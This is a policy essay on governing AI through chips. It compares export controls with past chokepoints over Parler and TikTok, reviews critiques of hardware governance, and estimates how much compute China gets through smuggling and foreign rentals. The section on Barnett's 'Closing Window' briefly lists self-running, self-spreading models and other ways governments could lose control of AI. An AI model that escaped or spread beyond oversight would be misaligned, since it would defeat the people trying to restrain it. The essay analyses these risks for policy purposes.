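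EFF lists several arrangements of this kind. Payment processors adopted best practices against copyright infringement and counterfeit goods in 2011. Two domain registries, Radix and Donuts, agreed to a program for suspending domains that the film industry accuses of piracy. An advertising industry guideline keeps accused sites out of advertising networks.

These agreements show that intermediaries could act against websites on a large scale when somebody influential wanted them to. The sites involved, however, were mostly small and had little support. A payment firm loses very little by dropping a pirate site, whereas an advertising network that dropped Facebook would lose a large part of its market, if it had any role there at all. Facebook and Google sell their own advertising, so the platforms that worried governments most had already taken over a service that other sites got from intermediaries.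 EFF and Tusikov, who did much to document these points of control, also regard their use as a threat to free speech and democratic accountability, so some of the apparent lack of will to use them was principled objection.

### Parler in January 2021

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google removed it from its app store on 8 January and Apple did the same the next day. Both said Parler was not dealing with posts that encouraged violence. Amazon, which hosted the service, gave the same reason when it took Parler offline on the night of 10 January. Parler sued Amazon, and a federal judge in Seattle declined to order Amazon to restore the service.

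Three companies shut down the social network Parler within three days, faster than any regulator could have. None was acting on a government order, and an American government probably could not have given one, because Parler's users were mostly engaged in lawful political speech. The case is good evidence that the chokepoint existed, but weaker evidence that governments could have used it.

Parler returned to the web in mid-February with a smaller hosting company. The app stores were harder to replace. Apple readmitted Parler in the spring, after it agreed to stricter moderation, and Google waited until September 2022. The hosting market had many other sellers, as it did in 2004, but a company that wanted an app on the iPhone in practice had to go through Apple's App Store. This dependence dates only from July 2008, when Apple opened the store. By then Facebook had already reached close to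 100 million users through ordinary web browsers.

### TikTok from 2020 to 2026

The fullest test of the view concerned TikTok, a much larger platform with more than 170 million users in the United States, and involved all three branches of the American government. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, develops and maintains the recommendation algorithm in China and is subject to Chinese laws on cooperation with the country's intelligence services.

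President Trump first tried to restrict TikTok in August 2020, using emergency economic powers. The Commerce Department then prohibited a list of transactions with ByteDance, including carrying the app in app stores and hosting it. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect, finding that they went beyond the president's powers. Trump also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The Biden administration spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating an agreement that would have avoided a sale, but its officials decided that ByteDance's proposal did not reduce the risk enough. During these years the intermediaries existed and the president was willing to act, but he lacked the legal authority.

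In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The House approved a first version in March by 352 votes to 65. In April it approved a revised version by 360 to 58, as part of a package that included foreign aid, and the Senate passed the package by 79 to 18. President Biden signed it on 24 April.

The act prohibits certain services that "distribute, maintain, or update" an app controlled by a foreign adversary. It covers app stores and internet hosting services, but it does not punish users or require internet providers to block anything. The civil penalty can reach $5,000 for each American user who got or kept access through the violation. For an app with 170 million American users, the penalty could in theory total $850 billion. The act names ByteDance and TikTok, and it lets the president designate other apps with more than a million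 monthly users if a foreign adversary controls them and they pose a significant threat to national security.

The prohibition was due to start after 270 days, on 19 January 2025, unless ByteDance sold TikTok. To qualify, a sale had to end the foreign adversary's control and rule out any operational relationship with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was progress toward a sale.

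TikTok and a group of its users argued that the act violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025 without a dissent, although two justices wrote separately. The Court accepted that effectively banning a platform of this size burdens its users' expression, and it assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. Laws that target speech for its content must pass the strictest test, which few survive. The Court found this law content-neutral because it was aimed at foreign control and because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans. The law therefore had to pass only an intermediate test, and it did. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, since data collection is common practice and TikTok's scale and exposure to a foreign adversary set it apart.

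TikTok shut off its American service on the evening of 18 January and restored it the next day, after Trump, who was about to take office again, promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the act for 75 days, and the department told companies they would face no liability. Apple and Google put the app back in mid-February. Most people who already had TikTok on their phones kept using it in the meantime, so four weeks without the app stores did the platform little visible harm. Trump renewed the delay in April, June and September, well past the single 90-day extension that Congress had allowed.

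The ban was therefore law for a year without being applied. It ended on 22 January 2026, when ByteDance and a group of investors completed a joint venture for the American service. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX took 15 percent each. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the act treats a company as under foreign control. Other investors, including affiliates of ByteDance's existing shareholders, hold the remaining 35.1 percent. The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data. Trump had declared the arrangement a qualifying sale in September 2025, but some members of Congress doubted that licensing the algorithm met the requirement to end cooperation with ByteDance.

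TikTok is the strongest case for this view. A threat to app stores and hosts made one of the world's most valuable private companies give up majority ownership of its American service. The case also shows that a government can lack the will to use a chokepoint even when the law allows it. Congress had passed the law and the Supreme Court had upheld it, but the president still declined to enforce it. American chip policy has also had reversals.

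### How these points differ from chips

All of these measures restrict how a service is distributed, not how it is built. While American politicians argued over TikTok, ByteDance went on developing the recommendation algorithm in China, and the 2024 act could not have prevented this. Chip controls, by contrast, can stop a model from being built. By the time a platform is important enough for a government to cut off, it also has many users who don't want to lose it. This helps explain why two presidents left the TikTok ban unenforced, Biden for the one full day it was in effect during his term and Trump for the following year.

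Distribution may be a better place than hardware to regulate social media, whose harms come from wide use. An app store or an internet provider can apply one country's rules there without affecting other countries. Better algorithms weaken limits on chips but not controls on distribution, because a more efficient recommender system still has to reach phones through the same store. Distribution controls do very little, however, against somebody who trains a dangerous model for private use.

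In the United States, the largest difference between chip controls and social media regulation is constitutional. Zittrain's examples repeatedly ended in court, and the TikTok law survived because the government could defend it without referring to what anyone posted. A law that punished app stores for carrying an American platform with a harmful ranking system would be much harder to defend, because the Supreme Court has recognized that choosing and presenting content can be speech. In the TikTok case, the Court remarked that the number of causal steps between a regulation and the burden on speech may affect whether the First Amendment applies. A limit on chip sales is several steps removed from anyone's post, so by that reasoning it should be easier to defend, although the Court has not ruled on one.

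Parler replaced its host in about five weeks, and nobody can replace TSMC or ASML in that time. Parler could do this because particular companies had refused to serve it, and it could buy from their competitors. The 2024 act bound every app store and hosting firm in the United States, so TikTok had no legal alternative in the country. A law can therefore create a chokepoint in a market with hundreds of sellers, but only if the sellers are within its jurisdiction. The chip chokepoints are stronger in this respect because, at the production steps with the fewest suppliers, buyers have almost no alternatives abroad.

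Most of these intermediaries can only provide service or withhold it. A registry that suspends a domain learns nothing about what the site was doing, and an app store can count downloads but cannot see how a feed treats a fourteen-year-old. Compute providers, by contrast, already meter what their customers use. Apple was a partial exception when it used the threat of exclusion to get stricter moderation from Parler. App stores could also set other conditions, such as age checks, and such requirements may be the closest social media equivalent to Suleyman's proposal for conditions on chip sales.

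### Recommender systems on AI chips

The contrast between platforms on ordinary servers and AI on scarce chips fits 2004 to 2011 much better than the present. Besides storing posts and delivering them to friends, modern platforms choose what to show each user. TikTok's main page is a personal feed, and its software learns from the videos a user watches, their comments and the accounts they follow. Ranking a huge stock of videos for hundreds of millions of people requires the kind of parallel arithmetic that AI accelerators do well.

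In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg recalled that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had been short of graphics processors in 2022, when it was trying to catch up with TikTok in recommending short videos. Meta ordered enough to do that, then doubled the order in case something else came along that needed them. Some of the computing power behind its language models therefore came from its effort to compete with TikTok. In January 2024, Zuckerberg said that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, or the equivalent of almost 600,000 including its other chips. Meta has also designed its own accelerator, which it first used for ranking and recommendations.

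The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's then-leading generation of chips in 2024, and that ByteDance ordered about 230,000, including a slower model that Nvidia made for China to comply with American rules. By these estimates, two of the largest social media companies are now among Nvidia's largest customers. The estimates don't show how many of the chips were used for recommendations, because both companies also build language models and can move chips between the two uses.

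Control of chips therefore gives governments some influence over social platforms that they did not have in 2010, though less than they have over frontier developers. Facebook ranked posts on ordinary processors for years, and a platform without accelerators could do so again, though its feed would be worse. A small new network can still start without accelerators. A chip shortage would mostly reduce the largest platforms' ability to hold people's attention, which is what their critics object to most.

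The American government's newest chip control exempts this use. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It requires a license when advanced chips go to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," and BIS names online retailers and social media companies as their typical users. BIS explains that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat." The threats it lists include better weapons, cyber-espionage and weaponized disinformation.

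The exemption is narrowly defined. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026), the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial products, services or content to users. It must also base its choices on user behavior, transaction history or the attributes of the items. The National Law Review (2026) describes the exemption as covering computing access used exclusively for a qualifying system, and notes that anyone who relies on it must file with BIS. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) also says that companies must report their use of the exemption.

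The new control applies to ByteDance, which is headquartered in Beijing. The company could rent computing power abroad to rank TikTok videos without a license if the system met the definition and BIS received the required filing. The exemption covers only this kind of remote access, so exporting advanced chips for ByteDance's own use still requires a license. If ByteDance also trained a chatbot at night on the cluster it used to rank videos, its access would no longer be exclusively for recommendations and would not qualify. A general-purpose language model adapted to choose videos would probably not qualify either, because it was not designed exclusively for that task.

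## The view that the hardware lever is fading or misused

BIS could exempt recommender systems from its new chip control only because it already had power over the chips. Some critics think that power is no longer enough to control AI. Others think it still works but that governments will lose it unless they act soon. A third group, with members in India, Brazil, South Africa and the United States, objects that it gives a few states and companies control over everyone else's computing.

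### Doubts about the chokepoint

In April 2026 the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that advanced chips stay in authorized locations. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that weak enforcement is only part of the reason. Treating chips as the chokepoint made sense during the Cold War, because a computer's power depended almost entirely on its hardware, but Chatham House thinks this logic no longer fits AI.

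High demand makes it worthwhile to smuggle chips through third countries, much as brokers and resellers reportedly kept the spyware trade growing despite export controls. Developers also get more out of their chips by improving algorithms, model design and the way finished models run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals, even though the controls did limit Chinese companies' computing power. A country benefits from AI only when its people and firms use it, so spreading a modest model quickly may matter as much as having the best one.

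DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a company short of chips can build a strong model, but weaker evidence that chips have stopped mattering, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more of them.

Sebastian Mallaby, who supported the chip controls in 2022, has come to share some of these doubts. He raised them with Chris McGuire, who worked on technology and China in the Biden White House, in the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Mallaby argued that if Chinese models trail by only three to six months, how quickly companies adopt AI may matter more than the gap. McGuire replied that the Biden administration had expected the controls to have more effect over time, because each generation of frontier models needs more chips and a country with a limited supply falls further behind. He thinks faster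 adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months, and that if China does deploy AI faster, the United States needs its technical lead even more. His argument depends on a forecast that the gap will grow.

Chatham House also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, which surprised American officials in 2023 because they had expected controls on 5G technology to prevent such a phone. McGuire argues that phones are a poor guide to AI, since a phone only has to be good enough and its chips are small and easier to make. AI chips are larger, more of them fail in production, and a developer needs a great many.

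Chatham House would keep export controls but add other controls. Governments could set training-compute thresholds, verify who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrict which queries people can run on a model and at what scale. A hostile state would find it much harder to get around all of these than to smuggle chips. Allied governments would need to act together, since evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national rules.

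This advice overlaps with the hardware view. A training-compute threshold works only if compute still matters, and the other layers would apply mainly to companies that run models in data centers. Sastry, Heim and their coauthors also wanted to work through such companies. The criticism is a stronger argument against relying on export controls alone than against governing AI through hardware more broadly.

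### The lever that governments could lose

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts much of the same evidence but concludes that governments should secure the lever while it still works. Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided the risks had become unacceptable.

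The plan he has in mind would ban training above a set amount of compute. States would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track production so that new chips went only to those sites, and let rival states check their compliance. They would also restrict research that undermined the ban, such as work on more efficient general-purpose algorithms. People could keep using existing models.

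Barnett wants governments to act before training because a dangerous model is hard to contain afterward. A finished model can run on a few chips, so governments would have to watch small clusters too. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because a state could not prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. He applies the same reasoning to models that are harmless in themselves but could help build a dangerous successor.

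Barnett describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Governments cannot track existing chips; governments cannot track new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Distributed training, which spreads one run across many sites; failure of research restrictions | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, and models that improve by running longer |
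| Dangerous models | | | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can run and spread by themselves |
| Political feasibility | Influence of AI companies; states refuse international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | |

Everything in the last column is information, either a method or a finished model, that people can copy without limit. Chips scattered among thousands of buyers are hard to collect, but they are physical objects that somebody could find. Most of the reversible obstacles are political. Leaders who would reject intrusive inspections today might accept them if they feared a catastrophe. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

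The problems also make each other worse. A more efficient algorithm is more dangerous when there are many untracked chips to run it on, and states are less likely to agree to verification if they don't trust the monitoring technology. Public dependence on AI could make restrictions politically difficult, as dependence on TikTok did for the TikTok ban.

Barnett does not say when the window will close, and he treats this uncertainty as a reason to act early. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do, so governments may pass a point of no return and realize it only later. He therefore recommends steps he thinks cost relatively little now. Governments would look for existing stocks of chips, require new chips to verify their location in order to work, and steer small buyers toward renting computing power in the cloud.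 They would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, track what new models can do, and pursue talks between the United States and China.

The ratings in the table are his judgments, supported by short arguments rather than measurements. The case for early action also depends on his claim that the first steps would impose little burden. The full plan would impose much more, since he expects a pause of more than a few months to require limits on AI research, perhaps enforced through regular interviews with researchers. People who think catastrophe unlikely will see less reason to prepare for a plan like this.

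### Resilience or non-proliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to develop much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They regard the risk of AI systems catastrophically turning against people's intentions as speculative. They oppose any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, an approach they call non-proliferation. Examples include export controls on chips, licenses for building models, and bans on open-weight models.

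Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation would be nearly impossible to enforce. Many organizations already publish their code and training methods, and a government or a rich company can afford to train a model. The cost of training also keeps falling, so monitoring data centers becomes less practical each year. A government that kept trying to enforce non-proliferation would need increasingly harsh measures.

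They also think it would make society more fragile. If only a few companies could build powerful models, many products would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all. Computer worms did so much damage in the 2000s because so many machines ran the same Windows software. Fewer researchers would have the close access to models that safety work requires. A country that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if somebody leaked a model.

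Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, with defenses placed where the harm would occur. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. Restricting access to dangerous biological materials likewise works against terrorists whether or not they use AI.

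Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with social media concerns proof of harm, not hardware. They suggest that regulators were slow to act on the platforms partly because it is hard to show that a platform caused a particular harm. When a car fails, the link between the car and the harm is usually clear, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. For uses that resemble social media, a government could control every advanced chip and still not know whether a chatbot was harming its users.

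In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call chip export controls "a modest intervention" of a kind that countries routinely make. But they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind frontier models, so the controls do little to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. To do more, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and access to commercial ones, and they worry that officials would keep asking for more power as AI improved. They recall that the American government once criminally investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, and that encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

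They share Kissinger and Allison's doubt about the nuclear comparison because they think AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counters that each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one. Both claims can be right, since chips are a bottleneck for training the next frontier model but hardly for running one that is already public.

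Resilience has weaknesses too. It requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. In their earlier essay, they also concede that making AI widely available could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they advise governments to be ready to change course. On Barnett's ratings, the release of a dangerous model is almost impossible to undo, so changing course then would be too late. Many of their other proposals, such as stronger cyberdefense and incident reporting, could go ahead alongside chip controls. The main conflict is over whether to encourage open models and more competitors.

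### Surveillance of computing

Some advocates of chip controls want to build them into the hardware. Vipra, a researcher at the FGV law school in Rio de Janeiro, objects in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) to chips that would let a third party monitor their use and shut them down remotely. Vipra expects governments to extend such powers beyond their original purpose. Police forces, for example, may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. A government could likewise use controls meant for dangerous computing to stop computing that is merely inconvenient, or that competes with a company it favors. Vipra also compares the controls to the digital locks on films, which tied customers to particular providers.

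Advocates of compute governance acknowledge part of this criticism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a warning by Heim and two colleagues that intrusive measures "risk infringing on civil liberties", and notes concerns that oppressive officials could misuse chip registries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that governments could deny computing power for political reasons. It proposes that chips from different makers use open standards to prove what they are running, and that several countries share oversight.

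In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, against the surveillance objection. Under the plan, chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Most people would never encounter these rules, because an AI chip like the H100 costs about $40,000 and ordinary laptops don't contain one. By Plan A's estimate, a developer using only consumer devices would need 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do secretly.

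Alexander compares the scheme to the regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, keep their stocks secure and submit to inspections. Doctors and patients find the system annoying, and there are occasional shortages, but he does not think it has created a surveillance state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends exempting most small-scale and non-AI computing, as did Sastry, Heim and their coauthors.

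Alexander concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. If consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or have the chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. He also worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power without the parts that spread it.

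Several readers of Astral Codex Ten objected to the redesign in the comments. One argued that ordinary hardware eventually outperforms older specialized hardware, so a fixed limit would come to cover good home computers. Another expected chipmakers to aim just below any limit, which would lead officials to keep widening the rules. Others answered that AI chips are measurably different from ordinary ones, and that the law often has to draw arbitrary lines, such as the number of rodent hairs American regulators tolerate in apple butter. These comments contain few numbers, but they identify what Alexander's reply depends on. The rules can leave personal computers alone only while training a dangerous model takes far more computing power than people have at home.

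The reply also doesn't fully answer Vipra's objection, which is about who controls advanced AI chips, including those that universities and companies need. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in data centers at any time. If Brazil joined, its laboratories could depend on the goodwill of two foreign governments. In return, smaller powers would receive a share of the computing power. Alexander also argues that doing nothing would not prevent power from concentrating, because one company would then probably win the AI race.

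### Countries that depend on foreign chips

*Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (Kotasthane, 2026) examines the American controls from India's point of view. Kotasthane, an Indian policy analyst, accepts that they achieved their immediate aim. China still can't make the most advanced chips, and the controls may have given the United States two to three more years of advantage in chipmaking. But he thinks the controls failed to hold back Chinese AI, because companies there made up for weaker chips with plentiful energy, better algorithms and many engineers. He would consider keeping the restrictions on the best lithography machines, but not those on chips.

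India relies mostly on American chips and cloud services, and Kotasthane doubts that a supplier without competitors would offer it reliable access on reasonable terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's chip imports at 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, a sixth of what the largest AI site held by June 2025. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May without replacing it. Kotasthane rules out Huawei's chips for India on security grounds, but he welcomes Chinese open-weight models because they run on any suitable hardware. He also wants India to fund software that makes switching between chip makers easier. Barnett, by contrast, wants governments to keep the chip industry concentrated because that makes chips easier to track.

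India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals, in February 2026. In *The Politics of Inevitability*, a post from the Geneva Graduate Institute, Schoemaker (2026) argues that the coalition makes access to computing power conditional on political alignment, leaving states with little capacity of their own to choose between blocs. *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), from the South African Institute of International Affairs, likewise argues that whoever owns the machines sets the terms. Africa has about 1 percent of the world's data center capacity, and foreign owners can raise prices or cut off access.

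Chips therefore give only a few governments a lever they lacked over social media. Almost any country could order its own internet providers to block a platform, but most have no important chip supplier within their jurisdiction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that countries in the "Compute Desert", which have little or no AI hardware, can hardly use compute governance to influence AI.

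Ending the controls would not remove this inequality, because a few firms would still make the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that international oversight could at least use that concentration to check compliance. Electricity is also a limit. SAIIA reports that Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data center in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity.

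Denying chips to a country also gives it a reason to make its own. The Takshashila Institution (2026), the Indian think tank that published Kotasthane's paper, argues that this can make the targeted country stronger in the long run. Vipra points out that the more valuable AI is, the more China will spend on its own chips. There were signs of this in 2025. Washington banned sales of the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, then allowed them again in July. Kotasthane writes that Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying the chip, citing possible backdoors, and that by August Nvidia had asked its suppliers to suspend production.

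*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that the existing supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build and is unlikely to become less concentrated soon. That is a good reason to expect the lever to last for some years, but a weaker one to expect it to be permanent. Vipra adds that if hardware controls fail to hold back China, governments and companies will still have the monitoring powers the controls gave them.

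Mallaby also objected in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the United States, by treating China as the main danger, may have lost the chance to work with it on keeping AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answered that there had been no real chance of such a partnership, because Beijing sees arms control as something the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union. Mallaby had recently visited China and found academics and company leaders debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions. The dispute matters for Barnett's plan, which needs both countries to agree.

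### Four questions

The views for and against the hardware lever depend on the answers to four questions:

1. How much computing power escapes the controls? If Chinese developers can smuggle, rent or make enough chips to stay near the frontier, Chatham House and Kotasthane are right to doubt the controls.
2. Will dangerous AI keep needing large clusters? Barnett's training limits would fail if it did not, and Alexander could no longer promise that the rules would leave home computers alone.
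3. Does control of chips reach harms from use? Most of the harms of social media were of this kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defenses against the misuse of AI belong there too.
4. Will governments use the lever, and for what? It is no help against dangerous AI if they leave it unused, and Vipra expects them to use it for other purposes.

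## How much computing power escapes the controls

The United States has used hardware controls most aggressively against China, so China is the best place to measure how much computing power escapes them. BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, and separate controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese factories can make. Chinese companies have still obtained computing power by buying chips that the rules allow, buying smuggled chips, renting chips in foreign data centers, and buying chips made in China.

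Only smuggling breaks the chip controls outright. Renting chips was generally legal until November 2026, but it probably gave Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did. The estimate of how much escapes the controls depends on whether it includes renting, which roughly triples the total.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), by Aqib Zakaria, estimates the computing power from all four sources. The table gives his figures in H100-equivalents (H100e), with the main weakness of each.

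| Source | Median estimate | 90% range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers did not always break out early sales to China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | Most smuggling never becomes public |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | The chips may not reach their advertised speeds |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Rental contracts are private |
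| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | No allowance for chips that have burned out |

Zakaria puts the world total at about 20 million H100e, of which Chinese companies could use about 14 percent. The chips inside China come to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent, close to the 10 percent Epoch AI estimated from customs data. A reader of the article cited a Chinese government speech in which the country's AI compute was given as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaflop, it equals roughly 1.6 million H100e.

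### Legal imports

The total for legal sales is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. That total depended heavily on how the rules were worded. The October 2022 controls covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

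Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million of them by April 2025, equivalent to only 224,000 H100e. But Zakaria thinks the H20's very fast memory makes it arguably better than an H100 for inference, an advantage that H100e counts don't include.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), gives a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI compute and about 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied more than half of China's compute.

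Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling into China in two ways, by looking at chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and at chips reaching Chinese buyers. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results.

For the export end, Epoch AI collected smuggling allegations from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of this total. One is an indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the other is based on press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The Supermicro indictment describes only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, although it alleges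 that most of the rest went there too. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the servers had arrived, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had.

These are only the cases that became public, so the next step is a correction for the others:

smuggled total ≈ alleged chips that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light.

Nobody has measured what share of smuggled chips is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25 percent, guided by detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), and let it vary from 10 to 80 percent. Its median estimate of the total smuggled was 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Multiplying that median by 25 percent implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips really arrived. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3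 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, or about 165,000 at 80 percent. Uncertainty about the detection rate accounts for most of the width of the range.

Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. The Financial Times reported over $1 billion in sales between April and July 2025, nearly $400 million by one seller. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000, with a higher ceiling for the months when Washington had banned the H20). It then added a share for chips that companies bring in without a dealer, which gave a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

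This method can miss companies that bypass dealers, and can overcount if dealers exaggerate their sales or several advertise the same stock. Fewer reporters counted dealers in 2025, when most of the smuggling took place.

Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the export end. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence. Averaging also produced a narrower range than either method alone, as Epoch AI notes, so the real range of uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

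Earlier estimates were lower. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the volume was still fairly small but expected it to grow. It later estimated that smugglers had brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer method from this study, and Zakaria also based his figure on it. After the Supermicro indictment became public, Zakaria raised his median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

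Customs records can be used to check estimates of smuggling without relying on cases where smugglers were caught. A September 2026 Epoch AI analysis, summarized in its *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. At the prices implied by the Supermicro and Financial Times cases (roughly 44,000 to 56,000 H100e per billion dollars), that amount would buy 140,000 to 180,000 H100e.

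Many of the chips in that amount are probably also in the 660,000, so the two can't simply be added. Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how each classifies a server or records its origin. The comparison covers only one route, and only goods that Chinese customs recorded. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, found further cases in six months of government documents and trade data, and concluded that its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

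### Rented data centers abroad

A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing anything. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about 1.03 million Nvidia H100 chips this way, more than any other source supplied. Projects in Southeast Asia make up the largest part, especially a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. These sites hold leading chips that Nvidia could not have sold to a buyer in China.

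Zakaria listed the known clusters, gave each a range based on tender documents and press reports, and multiplied the total by a guessed factor to allow for unreported clusters. When he asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese customers, none would tell him. He calls this the most uncertain of his estimates.

He also doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection seems weak, because the heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same building, and the engineers can be anywhere. One reader replied that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

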